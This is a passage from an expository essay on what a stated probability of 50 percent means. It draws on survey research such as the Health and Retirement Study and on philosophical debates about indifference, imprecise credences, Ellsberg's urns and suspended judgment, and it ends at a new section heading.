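# Fifty percent as a stated probability: considered estimate or default guess

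## What a 50 percent answer can mean

A stated probability is a number, usually a percentage, that a person gives for how likely an event is to happen or a claim is to be true. Pollsters collect these numbers from the public, and forecasters and risk analysts produce their own. An answer of 50 percent is harder to interpret than most because people arrive at it in different ways.

An answer of 50 percent can be a considered estimate or a default guess, and the number alone doesn't show which. A considered 50 reports a judgment that the event is about as likely as not. Someone whose coin has landed heads in about half of many thousands of tosses can give a considered 50 for the next toss. So can someone who has spent a week with the polls for a close election and found about as much in favour of one candidate as of the other. A default 50 comes from someone who has no estimate or has made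 no effort to form one. For example, a person asked in a telephone survey how likely double-digit inflation is within ten years may never have thought about it, and may say "fifty-fifty" just to have something to say.

Answers of exactly 50 are common enough for the difference to matter. The 1998 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, reached more than 22,000 people. It included seventeen questions that asked for a probability from 0 to 100, on subjects from inflation to the respondent's own chance of living to 75. Lillard and Willis (2001), in *Cognition and Wealth*, found that 15 percent of the answers were exactly 50. Another 52 percent were 0 or 100, and respondents refused 5 percent of the questions, so the other ninety-eight whole numbers accounted for the remaining 28 percent. Survey researchers call 0, 50 and 100 focal answers because people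 choose them far more often than nearby numbers.

Answers of 50 are more common on some subjects than on others. They made up 32 percent of the answers about double-digit inflation and 29 percent of those about general economic and political events, but only 11 percent of those about matters largely under a person's own control, such as still working at 62. Refusals followed the same pattern, at 12 percent for the general events and 3 percent for the personal matters, which suggests that people answer 50 when they know little about the subject. But the comparison is imperfect because some questions have an obvious answer for many people. Two thirds of the answers about moving house within two years were 0, for instance, and those people had no reason to answer 50, however carefully they thought.

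### Chance and ignorance

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It belongs to the person, so two people who know different things can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introductory essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a coin. The coin has no built-in 50 percent chance of heads, since it lands the same way whenever someone tosses it in exactly the same way. Someone who says 50 percent is reporting that they know too little about the coming toss to favour either side.

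Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The essay illustrates the difference with two coins, one about to be tossed and one already lying under a cup. Both deserve a credence of 50 percent in heads, but no chance remains in the coin under the cup, and someone may have looked at it. If a stranger offers two-to-one odds on heads for the toss, the bet is a good one. The same offer from the person who hid the coin is a reason to suspect tails, so a bettor should lower the credence in heads before deciding whether to accept.

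In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Heads came up 175,421 times, a share of 0.5001, which is strong support for saying 50 percent. But the coins landed on the side that had started face up in 50.8 percent of tosses. This figure varied considerably between people, reaching 60.1 percent over one participant's 2,800 tosses. So 50 percent is the right estimate for an onlooker unless they know which side started up, in which case it is slightly wrong.

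A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that nobody knows that the world is deterministic, and that chances in the world and degrees of belief can both exist. That may well be true, but to interpret a 50 percent answer, it is enough to ask whether the speaker could have learned something beforehand that would have changed the number, and by how much.

### Four readings of a 50

In *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, Hudomiet and Willis (2012) studied people's answers when interviewers asked for their chance of living to a given age. They point out that an answer of 50 percent may express a precise belief, like one about a fair coin, or a looser belief that the event is about as likely to occur as not. The respondent may also be rounding, or may be using "50-50" as a synonym for "I don't know" or even "God only knows".

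A speaker who knows the chance is 50 percent understands the process or has a long record of its outcomes, so more thought would add nothing. Few questions outside games of chance are like this. Far more often, a considered 50 rests on balanced evidence. Someone estimating their chance of living to 80 might start from a life table, which gives the average for people of their age and sex with hardly any error, and then ask how well that average applies to them. A father who died at 60 lowers the estimate, a mother still alive at 90 raises it, and the result may be close to 50. It could as easily have been 40 or 65, and the respondent has less than a minute to work it out.

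Rounding also makes a 50 less precise. Most answers other than 0, 50 and 100 are multiples of five, so a person whose credence is 48 or 52 will normally say 50, which does little harm. Some people may round much more coarsely. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, two economists whose work Hudomiet and Willis discuss, treat focal answers as an extreme form of rounding, in which a respondent uses only 0, 50 and 100. Taken literally, this means that anyone whose credence is between 25 and 75 percent would say 50, so a person who thinks the event fairly unlikely would give the same answer as one who thinks it fairly likely.

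Some people answer 50 without having made an estimate. Whether one half is the right number for a person in that position is disputed, and researchers have had to ask follow-up questions to learn how many survey 50s are of this kind. A person's track record may not show whether their 50s are estimates. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so someone who says 50 to every question will look well calibrated if half of the events occur.

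### Two beliefs with the same average

The election watcher has some confidence in the number itself, while the person on the telephone has none. Statisticians represent this difference with a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible values of a probability. If we don't know how a coin was made, its long-run share of heads might be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the second-order distribution gives each possible value a weight. The credence that the next toss will land heads is the weighted average of those values.

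The Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, is a common tool for this purpose. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The two numbers are easiest to read as counts. Someone who treats every value of the probability as equally likely starts with Beta(1,1), a flat line. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, α then increases by one each time the event happens, and β increases by one each time it doesn't.

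Beta(50,50) describes the belief of someone who started from the flat distribution, Beta(1,1), and has since seen 49 successes and 49 failures. Both distributions have an average of 1/2, so a person holding either belief says 50 percent. But Beta(50,50) has about 95 percent of its weight between 0.40 and 0.60, while Beta(1,1) spreads the same weight from 0.025 to 0.975.

| Successes seen | Credence, starting from Beta(1,1) | Credence, starting from Beta(50,50) |
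|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.500 |
| 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 51/101 = 0.505 |
| 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 52/102 = 0.510 |
| 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 53/103 = 0.515 |

The person who began with the flat line now says 80 percent, while the one with 98 earlier observations has barely moved and would need 150 successes in a row to reach the same figure. Philosophers use the word "resilience" for how little a credence would move in response to new evidence. *Credal resilience*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, similarly compares a tested coin with an untested one when each lands heads four times. It adds that information is usually worth more to someone whose credence has little resilience, because it is more likely to change that credence.

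The difference does not matter for a single bet. Hudomiet and Willis show that in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, only the average of the second-order distribution affects the calculation. When the bet repeats, the spread matters too. Lillard and Willis compare two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls of a single colour, with red and black equally likely. A player draws twice, putting the ball back in between, and receives $100,000 for each red ball and $50,000 for each black. Either urn pays $150,000 on average. The mixed urn pays $150,000 half the time, and $200,000 or $100,000 a quarter of the time each. The single-colour urn pays $200,000 or $100,000 with equal chances, so a cautious player who must stay with one urn will avoid it. A player who may switch after the first draw does better to start with the single-colour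 urn. If the first ball is red, the second will be too, and if it is black, the player can move to the mixed urn. This raises the average to $162,500.

A carefully considered answer of 50 percent can still have low resilience. *The Ap distribution*, a LessWrong post on an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, uses the example of a coin that is certain to land the same way every time, though the person tossing it does not know which way. The person's credence in heads is 50 percent, the second-order distribution consists of two spikes, at 0 and at 1, and one toss shows which is correct. Hudomiet and Willis give a similar example of a person who may have inherited a genetic disease, and whose chance of reaching old age is therefore either poor or good. They doubt that such cases are common enough to explain the number of 50s in surveys.

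Beta(1,1) does not quite describe the person on the telephone either. Its flat line represents a definite opinion that all values are equally likely, and someone who has never considered the question may not have even that opinion.

### Fifty percent by a given year

In forecasts, which often take the form "a 50 percent chance by 2045", the questioner may have supplied the 50. A questioner can ask how likely a technology is to exist by a given year, or ask for the year by which it has a 50 percent chance of existing. Someone who answers the second question with "2045" has named a median date, meaning they think the technology is as likely to arrive before 2045 as after it, if "never" counts as a later date.

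In the 2002 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, respondents under 70 gave the percent chance that they would live to be at least 80, and older respondents gave it for higher target ages. A survival curve, which Hudomiet and Willis fit to these answers, connects this question to one that asks for the age a person has a 50 percent chance of reaching. The curve gives the chance of still being alive at every later age, and the median is the age at which that chance falls to one half. If a person of 60 says 50 about reaching 80 and means it, then 80 is that person's median. If the 50 is a default, any curve the person could draw on reflection might cross one half at 72 or at 91, and we can't tell which from the answer.

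Median dates can hide just as much ignorance. Two people may both say 2045 when one is nearly sure the event will happen between 2040 and 2050 and the other would not be surprised if it happened next year or never happened. Their uncertainty lies in the spread of dates around the median. To learn that spread, a questioner has to ask for other dates, such as the years by which each person thinks the event has a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of happening.

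## Whether ignorance should be stated as one half

Someone who says "fifty-fifty" because nothing better comes to mind can still defend the answer. If they know of no reason to favour "yes" over "no", any number other than 50 percent would favour one of them without a reason. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this defence works. If it does, 50 percent is a fair report of ignorance. Otherwise, people with no idea should answer in some other way.

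### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence gives no reason to favour any of them. Two possibilities get 1/2 each, and n possibilities get 1/n each. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), but thought it needed strict limits.

The principle works very well in some cases. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. We have almost no evidence, yet our credence should clearly be close to 50 percent, because any argument for "even" is matched by an equally good one for "odd". Dividing the possibilities more finely gives the same answer. If we sort the numbers by their remainder when divided by four, the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 get 1/4 each, and the two even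 ones add up to 1/2.

Keynes used a book of unknown colour to show how the principle of indifference fails. The book is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. But it is also blue or not blue, and black or not black, so blue and black get 1/2 each. A book of one colour can't be two of these at once, so the three probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

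If we list the colours separately instead, the probability of red depends on the list. Red gets 1/4 if the list is red, blue, black and "other", and 1/6 if it also includes green and white. People tend to split probability evenly over whatever options a question lists. With a pack of cards, we can give "spade" 1/4 rather than 1/2 because we know that the four suits are the same size, but we have no such knowledge about the book's possible colours.

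*Simplicity and indifference*, a blog post, describes a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that is harder to resolve. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. How likely is the next cube to have a side of 1 cm or less? Half of the possible lengths are below 1 cm, which suggests 1/2. But the cubes' volumes range from 0 to 8 cm³, and a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1 cm³, which suggests 1/8. The area of a face ranges from 0 to 4 cm², which suggests 1/4.

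A finer list doesn't help because a continuous range has no finest division. Someone who thinks in lengths will say that the next cube has a 50 percent chance of a side below 1 cm. Someone with the same information about the factory who thinks in volumes will say it has a 50 percent chance of a volume below 4 cm³, which means a side below about 1.59 cm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example from climate science, in which the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. An even spread of probability over one is an uneven spread over the other, so a scientist can't be indifferent about both.

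Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, have several replies. Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* offers a partial solution based on explanatory priority, which is to spread probability evenly over the quantity that explains the others. If a machine in the factory cuts each cube to a set length, we should spread probability evenly over the possible lengths. If it pours a measured amount of metal into a mould, we should spread it evenly over the possible volumes. This advice is sensible if we know how the factory works, but in the puzzle we don't.

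Another reply is to choose, from the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. This gives 1/2 for a coin, but for less tidy questions the result depends on the language we use to describe the possibilities. Jon Williamson, who defends the method, argues that our choice of language already contains some of our evidence. That may be true of established scientific terms, but it is hard to believe of a list of colours that a survey writer has just made up.

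Subjective Bayesians such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti do not use the principle. On their view, a person's probabilities must be consistent with one another but can otherwise start anywhere. A credence of 1/2 in "red" is allowed, and so is 1/10, but 1/2 in each of three colours is not. The starting point matters less as evidence comes in. But when someone asks a question once and we have no evidence, the answer is just the starting point, and the listener learns very little about the subject from a 50.

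### Weight of evidence

Even where one half is clearly the right number, it doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Keynes noticed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but that either way it gives us "a more substantial basis" for the conclusion. He called this the weight of the evidence, as distinct from its balance, which is how far it favours one side. If we toss a coin a hundred times and about half the tosses are heads, the evidence is evenly balanced and has a good deal of weight. If we know nothing about the coin, the balance is also even, but there is no weight.

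Karl Popper described what he called the paradox of ideal evidence in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. They then receive a report on an enormous number of tosses, in which heads came up almost exactly half the time, and their probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. In probability theory, evidence is irrelevant to a claim if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged. So even the best possible evidence about the penny counts as irrelevant to how it will land.

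The usual answer is that the report changes other probabilities. Before reading it, the person had little confidence that the penny's long-run share of heads was close to one half, and afterwards they are nearly certain. Their credence has also become far more resilient, as in the earlier comparison of two Beta distributions. I think this answers Popper well, since the theory doesn't require a single number to represent everything a person knows.

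A difference in resilience does not explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin than on the unknown one, since expected utility theory treats the two bets alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could value bets more when they rest on resilient credences, but adds that this would depart from the standard theory as much as giving up single probabilities would.

### Ellsberg's urns

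Many people do prefer the bet with known chances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices of this kind that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. We draw one marble, and there are four bets on its color, each with the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Number of winning marbles |
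|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose such a person assigns probabilities r, b and y to the three colours. Preferring I to II means that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, which contradicts the first inequality.

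Ellsberg also described a version with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone who would rather bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black, seems to give each colour in the unknown urn a probability below 1/2, even though one of the two has to be drawn. If asked how likely red is from the unknown urn, this person may well say 50 percent, even though they don't treat it like the 50 percent of the known urn.

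We can explain the choices if the person has a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case. In the urn with 90 marbles, bet I is worth 1/3 of the prize and bet II is worth nothing, so the person takes I over II. Bet III is worth 1/3 and bet IV is worth 2/3, so the person takes IV over III.

The choices may not be rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers you a bet may know or control something you don't. A cautious person who suspects this could choose as Ellsberg described even with precise probabilities. Some later experiments also found the pattern less often than the older literature suggests. So the choices in Ellsberg's problem are good evidence that people distinguish a known probability of one half from an unknown one, but weaker evidence that they should.

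### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability represents a belief by a range, or more exactly by a set of probability functions. We can think of the set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they disagree. Mahtani, for example, uses a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for one claim about midsummer's day in London in 2026 and 0.01 to 0.05 for another. The first claim is still ranked as more likely, because every number in its range is higher than every number in the other.

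The codebreaker and statistician I. J. Good, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* counts among the early advocates of imprecise probabilities, thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to "some interval of values". His point would be modest if it were only about the limits of human brains. The philosopher James Joyce went further in papers from 2005 and 2010, arguing that imprecise credences are the right response to unspecific evidence, however clever the person is. Joyce would have us use a credence in heads of 0.5 for the tested coin, but the whole range from 0 to 1 for a coin that could have any bias.

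Elga rejects the view that evidence can fail to support any exact probability, but he gives perhaps the best example for it. A stranger on the street takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next item will be toothpaste? You have some evidence, but no symmetry to appeal to and no statistics on what such people carry. It is hard to see why 54 percent would be a better answer than 18 percent, and more computing power wouldn't help.

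Ranges also solve the problem of the book's colour. Someone with no idea what colour it is can hold a credence of 0 to 1 in red, in blue and in black without contradiction, because each assignment of probabilities in the set adds up properly. Ranges handle the cube factory too, since the set can include assignments that are uniform over length and others that are uniform over volume. Even precise numbers can lead to ranges. If two events each have a probability of 50 percent and we don't know how they are related, the probability that both happen could be anything from 0 to 50 percent.

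But the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how little evidence someone has. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses examine a coin, and one reports a strong bias towards heads while the other reports a strong bias towards tails. We have more evidence than before they spoke, but the range may still be wide.

A range of exactly 0 to 1 has a more serious defect, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose we find evidence that is a thousand times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. A committee member who started at 1 percent moves to 91 percent. But members who started at 0 or 1 don't move at all, and some started so close to 0 that they barely move, so the range is still 0 to 1. A range of 1 to 99 percent would have shrunk to between 91 and almost 100 percent. Peter Walley, who wrote a standard book on the subject, regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state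 from which we shouldn't expect much, and recommended ranges slightly narrower than 0 to 1. That works, but it requires choosing the end points, and choosing 1 percent over 0.1 percent looks about as arbitrary as choosing a single number.

### White's coin

Roger White (2010) attacked imprecise probabilities with a puzzle about a fair coin. You know nothing about a claim, X, but White knows whether it is true. White writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of the coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. The coin lands with "X" facing up. What should your credence be that it landed heads?

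Before the toss, your credence in heads was 1/2, since the coin is fair. Now you know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if it is false. Suppose your credence in X was x. The coin could show "X" because X is true and it landed heads, with probability x/2, or because X is false and it landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2. Dividing x/2 by 1/2 gives x, so your credence in heads should now equal your credence in X.

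Nothing changes for someone who began with a credence of 1/2 in X. But someone with a range of 0 to 1 for X must now have a range of 0 to 1 for heads. The same happens if the coin shows "not X", because each committee member then moves from 1/2 to 1 − x, and these values also range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

White objects that you know in advance that your credence will be the range from 0 to 1 whichever side comes up. According to van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later, so you should have that range already, even though you know the coin is fair. White concludes that using a range is the mistake.

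Joyce and others reply that the toss is informative for every committee member except one who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. A member who is 90 percent sure of X becomes 90 percent sure of heads if "X" comes up and 10 percent sure if "not X" does. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 50 percent, as Reflection requires. The two ranges contain the same numbers but represent different beliefs, because heads now means that X is true in one case and false in the other. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum added in 2015 that the puzzle feels strange even with precise numbers, since few people would guess that seeing a painted coin land could make them 90 percent sure that it landed heads.

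I think these replies answer the charge that imprecise probabilities are inconsistent, but a practical problem remains. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and you judge everything by its worst case. Before you look at the coin, the ticket is worth $50 to you. After you look, its worst-case value is zero, so you would sell it for $10. If you foresee this, you will pay up to $40 to avoid looking.

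### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument is about money from the start. Suppose you care only about money, and your credence that it will rain tomorrow is a range of 10 to 80 percent. A bookmaker tells you he will offer you two bets, one right after the other, with no news about the weather in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens, so it seems foolish to refuse both.

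A person with a single credence p will never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, and someone at 50 percent values each bet at $2.50 and takes both. With your range, however, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10, so your committee disagrees about each bet. Under the natural rule, you may take or refuse either bet, which means you may refuse both and miss out on a certain $5.

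Elga considers several ways out. You could bet by the midpoint of your range, 45 percent, and pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But if the evidence was too vague to justify a credence of 45 percent, it is odd that it should justify a price of $45. You could instead let each choice narrow your range, so that refusing bet A leaves you at 60 to 80 percent and eager to take bet B. But then putting on a raincoat would be enough to make you confident of rain.

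Or you could leave your beliefs alone and plan to take bet B if you refuse bet A. Elga objects by comparing a situation in which Sally has just refused bet A and is considering bet B with one in which bet B is the only bet she ever hears of. The money at stake and her beliefs about rain are the same in both, so if she cares only about money, her earlier refusal can't affect what she should do now. Elga makes the same objection to the idea that refusing each bet is rational but refusing both in a row is not.

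In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdraws part of the argument and accepts that the worst-case rule gives the right choices on the bets if you think ahead. If you take bet A, adding bet B turns a possible loss into a sure $5, so you will take B as well. If you refuse A, bet B on its own could lose money, so you will refuse it and end with nothing. Foreseeing both outcomes, you take A. Elga points out that following the same rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information, as with White's coin.

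Other critics questioned whether refusing both bets is so bad. Isaac Levi had accepted years earlier that a rational person might do it, and Elga offers no further argument against someone who agrees with Levi. He only asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Chandler argues that Elga's principle for sequences of choices is stronger than Elga has justified, and that at least one kind of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker principle. One can also hold that the range describes your belief correctly and that the problem is in decision theory. People who can't rank two careers face similar problems when they make a series of choices, and we don't usually conclude that they must secretly have a ranking.

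Grilo (2026) endorsed the argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post that borrows Elga's title. Michael St Jules replied that someone with a range should take bet A simply to rule out refusing both bets. Grilo objected that ranges are supposed to leave people free to take or refuse A. St Jules answered that this holds only when A is the sole bet on offer. I find that convincing, because when B is also on offer, you have to consider how your choice about A will affect what you do about B.

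Imprecise probabilities also make forecasts harder to grade, because it is harder to reward people for reporting an honest range than an honest number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they really believe. Such rules exist for single probabilities, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that none exist for imprecise ones, a theorem that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*.

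Carr (2019) suggests a way to respect vague evidence without giving up single numbers. A person can have a precise credence and also be unsure whether it is the one their evidence supports. Someone might say 30 percent about the toothpaste and admit that 15 or 60 could be the better answer. This keeps the ordinary theory of betting and learning, but the person still needs a way to arrive at 30.

Elga's argument wouldn't restore the principle of indifference even if it worked. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has some precise credence, but explicitly allows that the same evidence might permit different credences. For the toothpaste, 20 percent and 70 percent could both be acceptable.

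### Suspending judgment

Perhaps a person with no idea whether a claim is true shouldn't have a credence in it at all. Alan Hájek argued in 1998 that suspending judgment about a claim is different from giving it a middling probability, and Jane Friedman has developed the view further. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman treats suspended judgment and agnosticism as the same state of mind. Ferrari and Incurvati explain that Friedman considers this state a distinct attitude that can't be defined as a lack of belief and disbelief. A person who has never thought about inflation lacks both but hasn't suspended judgment about it.

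Keynes's example of a book of unknown color shows the difference between suspending judgment and saying 50 percent. You can suspend judgment about whether the book is red, whether it is blue and whether it is black, but you can't have a credence of 1/2 in all three. Similarly, if you say 50 percent to each of twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions about which you know nothing, you are committed to odds of about a million to one against "yes" being right every time. Someone who suspends judgment on all twenty need not be so sure.

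Friedman (2013) extended this argument to infinitely many possibilities. Suppose you have no evidence that favours any of them. If they all got the same credence and it was above 0, the total would exceed 1, so each must get 0. Yet with no evidence for or against a possibility, it is surely permissible to suspend judgment about it. In that case suspending judgment can't be the same as having a credence somewhere between 0 and 1. Andrew del Rio replies in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) that the argument relies on two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence, and that once we separate them, it is either invalid or needs implausible premises. The three-colour case against a credence of one half doesn't depend on there being infinitely many possibilities.

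The standard reply is that we have to act, and our actions reveal a number. Suppose you must choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if the book is red. If you take the cash, you act like someone whose credence in "red" is below 40 percent. I can change the cash amount until you switch, and Ramsey and de Finetti would call the switching point your credence. If your credence is precise, at least one side of any bet is acceptable to you, so you can't refuse both sides of every bet, which suspending judgment would seem to involve.

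This shows that people have to choose, but I don't think it shows that a single credence lies behind their choices. A cautious person might switch at $20 for the ticket on "red" and also at $20 for a ticket on "not red". If these amounts measured credences, they would add up to $100.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided between them. A small bonus can reveal this difference between two people who would both give an event a 50 percent chance. Suppose each can choose between a $100 ticket on the event and a $100 ticket on a fair coin. If 50 percent is a person's considered estimate, they will be indifferent between the tickets, and an extra dollar on the coin ticket will lead them to choose it. Someone who has no idea about the event may still be just as undecided after the dollar is added.

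### Someone with no idea

Suppose an interviewer asks someone who knows nothing about future inflation how likely it is to go above 10 percent within ten years. To justify an answer of 50 percent by the principle of indifference, the respondent would need a reason to divide the possibilities at 10 percent, when the interviewer could as easily have asked about 5 or 20 percent. Someone who answers 50 percent to all three questions assigns no probability to a peak between 5 and 20 percent, a range most people would consider fairly likely.

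A subjective Bayesian may say 50, provided that they give a higher number for 5 percent and a lower one for 20, but they may also say 15. Elga would insist that a person should ideally have a precise number, but he doesn't specify which. On Carr's view, the person can give a number and doubt it. Joyce would have them give a range, perhaps a very wide one, and its midpoint need not be 50. The midpoint of 2 to 60 percent, for example, is 31. Friedman would let them say that they have suspended judgment if they have considered the question, and someone who hasn't considered it can say so.

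So one half is the right answer to a question like the one about births in 1984, where the two sides are alike, but none of these views makes it the right answer to every question we know nothing about. Interviewers often want a single number from 0 to 100, though, so a person who would rather give a range or no answer has to pick a number, and 50 is an easy choice.

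## How question wording and answer scales create extra 50s

How often people answer 50 depends partly on the question format. They give that answer more often when an open question asks them only to name a number from 0 to 100 than when they mark a printed scale of possible answers, even though the scale also includes 50.

### From "fifty-fifty" to 50

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Most answers should be low, with fewer and fewer further up the scale, but the surveys also found an unexpected "blip" at 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, proposed that people who have no idea whether something will happen think "it's fifty-fifty" and say 50 because the interviewer wants a number. They might not believe that one woman in two dies of breast cancer.

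The researchers tested the idea in two studies that compared open questions with a scale of explicit answers. With the scale, the extra 50s disappeared. Anyone who believed the chance was 50 percent could still have chosen 50, so the extra 50s on the open questions can't have been firm beliefs. The researchers think a scale of numbers makes people less likely to put their uncertainty into words. Reminding people of answers like 5 and 10, which come to mind less readily than "fifty-fifty", may also help.

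In a later experiment, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. They tested which format brought people's interpretations closest to a scheme that gives each phrase a numerical range. The blip at 50 was more of a problem with words alone than with either format that included numbers. This is further but indirect support for a link between the blip and words, because the participants were interpreting stated probabilities rather than estimating their own.

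A small cluster of 50s can greatly distort an average. Suppose 90 people out of 100 think an event has a 5 percent chance, and the other 10 have no idea and say 50. The median is still 5, but the average is 9.5, nearly twice what most people believe, and a health agency might conclude that the public exaggerates the risk. Unlikely events are useful for studying this problem because the extra 50s stand out. If most people thought the event was about as likely as not, the same ten answers would hardly change the average, and nobody could spot them in a chart.

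The phrase does not explain every cluster of 50s. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* applies a statistical model to answers from the Health and Retirement Study and attributes almost all the 50s on three of four questions to rounding. Both explanations can be right, because rounding may well explain a 50 from someone who thinks an event has a 45 percent chance but not from someone who thinks it has a 3 percent chance.

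### Who says 50, and about what

If people say 50 because of the phrase "fifty-fifty", they should say it less often when the phrase is an awkward reply to the question. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* by asking a large sample of adolescents and adults about risks in two formats. The singular format asks about the risk to one individual, and the distributional format asks for the percentage of a population affected. Respondents used 50 less often in the distributional format.

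The question "How likely is this smoker to get lung cancer?" invites the reply "fifty-fifty", while "What percentage of smokers get lung cancer?" does not, because people who don't know an amount rarely call it fifty-fifty. But the two questions are not interchangeable, since people may have reasons to expect to do better or worse than average. An interviewer who asks only about the population will get fewer 50s but will miss what people know about themselves.

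Children, less numerate respondents and adults with less education were more likely to say 50. They may have had trouble with percentages, or they may have known less about the risks. In either case, the extra 50s make comparisons between groups unreliable. Suppose everyone who has an opinion thinks a risk is 5 percent, but 4 percent of graduates and 20 percent of people who left school early have no opinion and say 50. The graduates' average is 6.8 percent and the early leavers' is 14 percent. The early leavers would seem to think the risk is about twice as high, when the groups differ only in how many people have no opinion.

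Respondents also said 50 more often about events over which they felt little control, which matches what Lillard and Willis found in the Health and Retirement Study. I don't think we can tell from this whether feeling a lack of control matters in itself, because people usually know less about things they can't influence. But "fifty-fifty" can also mean that something is up to fate, and a person could say it in that sense about an illness they have read a good deal about.

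### Correcting answers already collected

A better scale can't change answers already collected with open questions, so Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) developed two procedures for adjusting such data in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*. Each procedure infers how many people would have said 50 on a numerical scale, then redistributes the excess 50s.

This invented example uses simple proportions in place of the published formulas. Suppose 100 people answer an open question, and 25 of them say 50. On similar questions, a printed scale has reduced the number of 50s by three fifths, so we would expect only 10 people to say 50 with a scale. We treat the other 15 as excess and divide them among the remaining answers in proportion to how many people gave each one. Those answers came from 75 people, so the count for each answer grows by 15/75, or one fifth.

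| Answer | People giving it to the open question | People after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 40 | 48 |
| 30 percent | 20 | 24 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 10 |
| 70 percent | 15 | 18 |

The average answer falls from 33 percent to 29.6 percent.

The first step in this example assumes that a scale would have had the same effect on this question as on the earlier ones. The second assumes that the 15 people would otherwise have answered much like the 75, which is doubtful because people who say 50 tend to be younger, less educated and less numerate. Some of the 15 may have had no belief about the event, in which case no number is the right replacement. The correction also applies only to the group, since we can estimate that 10 of the 25 people meant 50 percent but can't identify them.

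Bruine de Bruin and colleagues checked both procedures on some of their own earlier data, then applied them to the judgments of experts in groundwater pollution and bioremediation, the use of living organisms such as bacteria to break down pollutants. So they did not think the problem was limited to lay people. Specialists are more likely to answer 50 because they know too little about a particular case than because they are bad with numbers. An expert may know a great deal about the bacteria that digest a solvent but have no idea whether those bacteria are active under a certain factory.

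Excess 50s are harder to estimate in an expert group. The evidence about a polluted site may really be balanced, and an expert may say 50 after long thought. Expert panels are also often small. If three people on a panel of eight say 50, a correction based on proportions would have to move one or two of them, and the result would depend heavily on the analyst's assumption. It would be simpler to ask the three what they meant.

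### Scales on a screen

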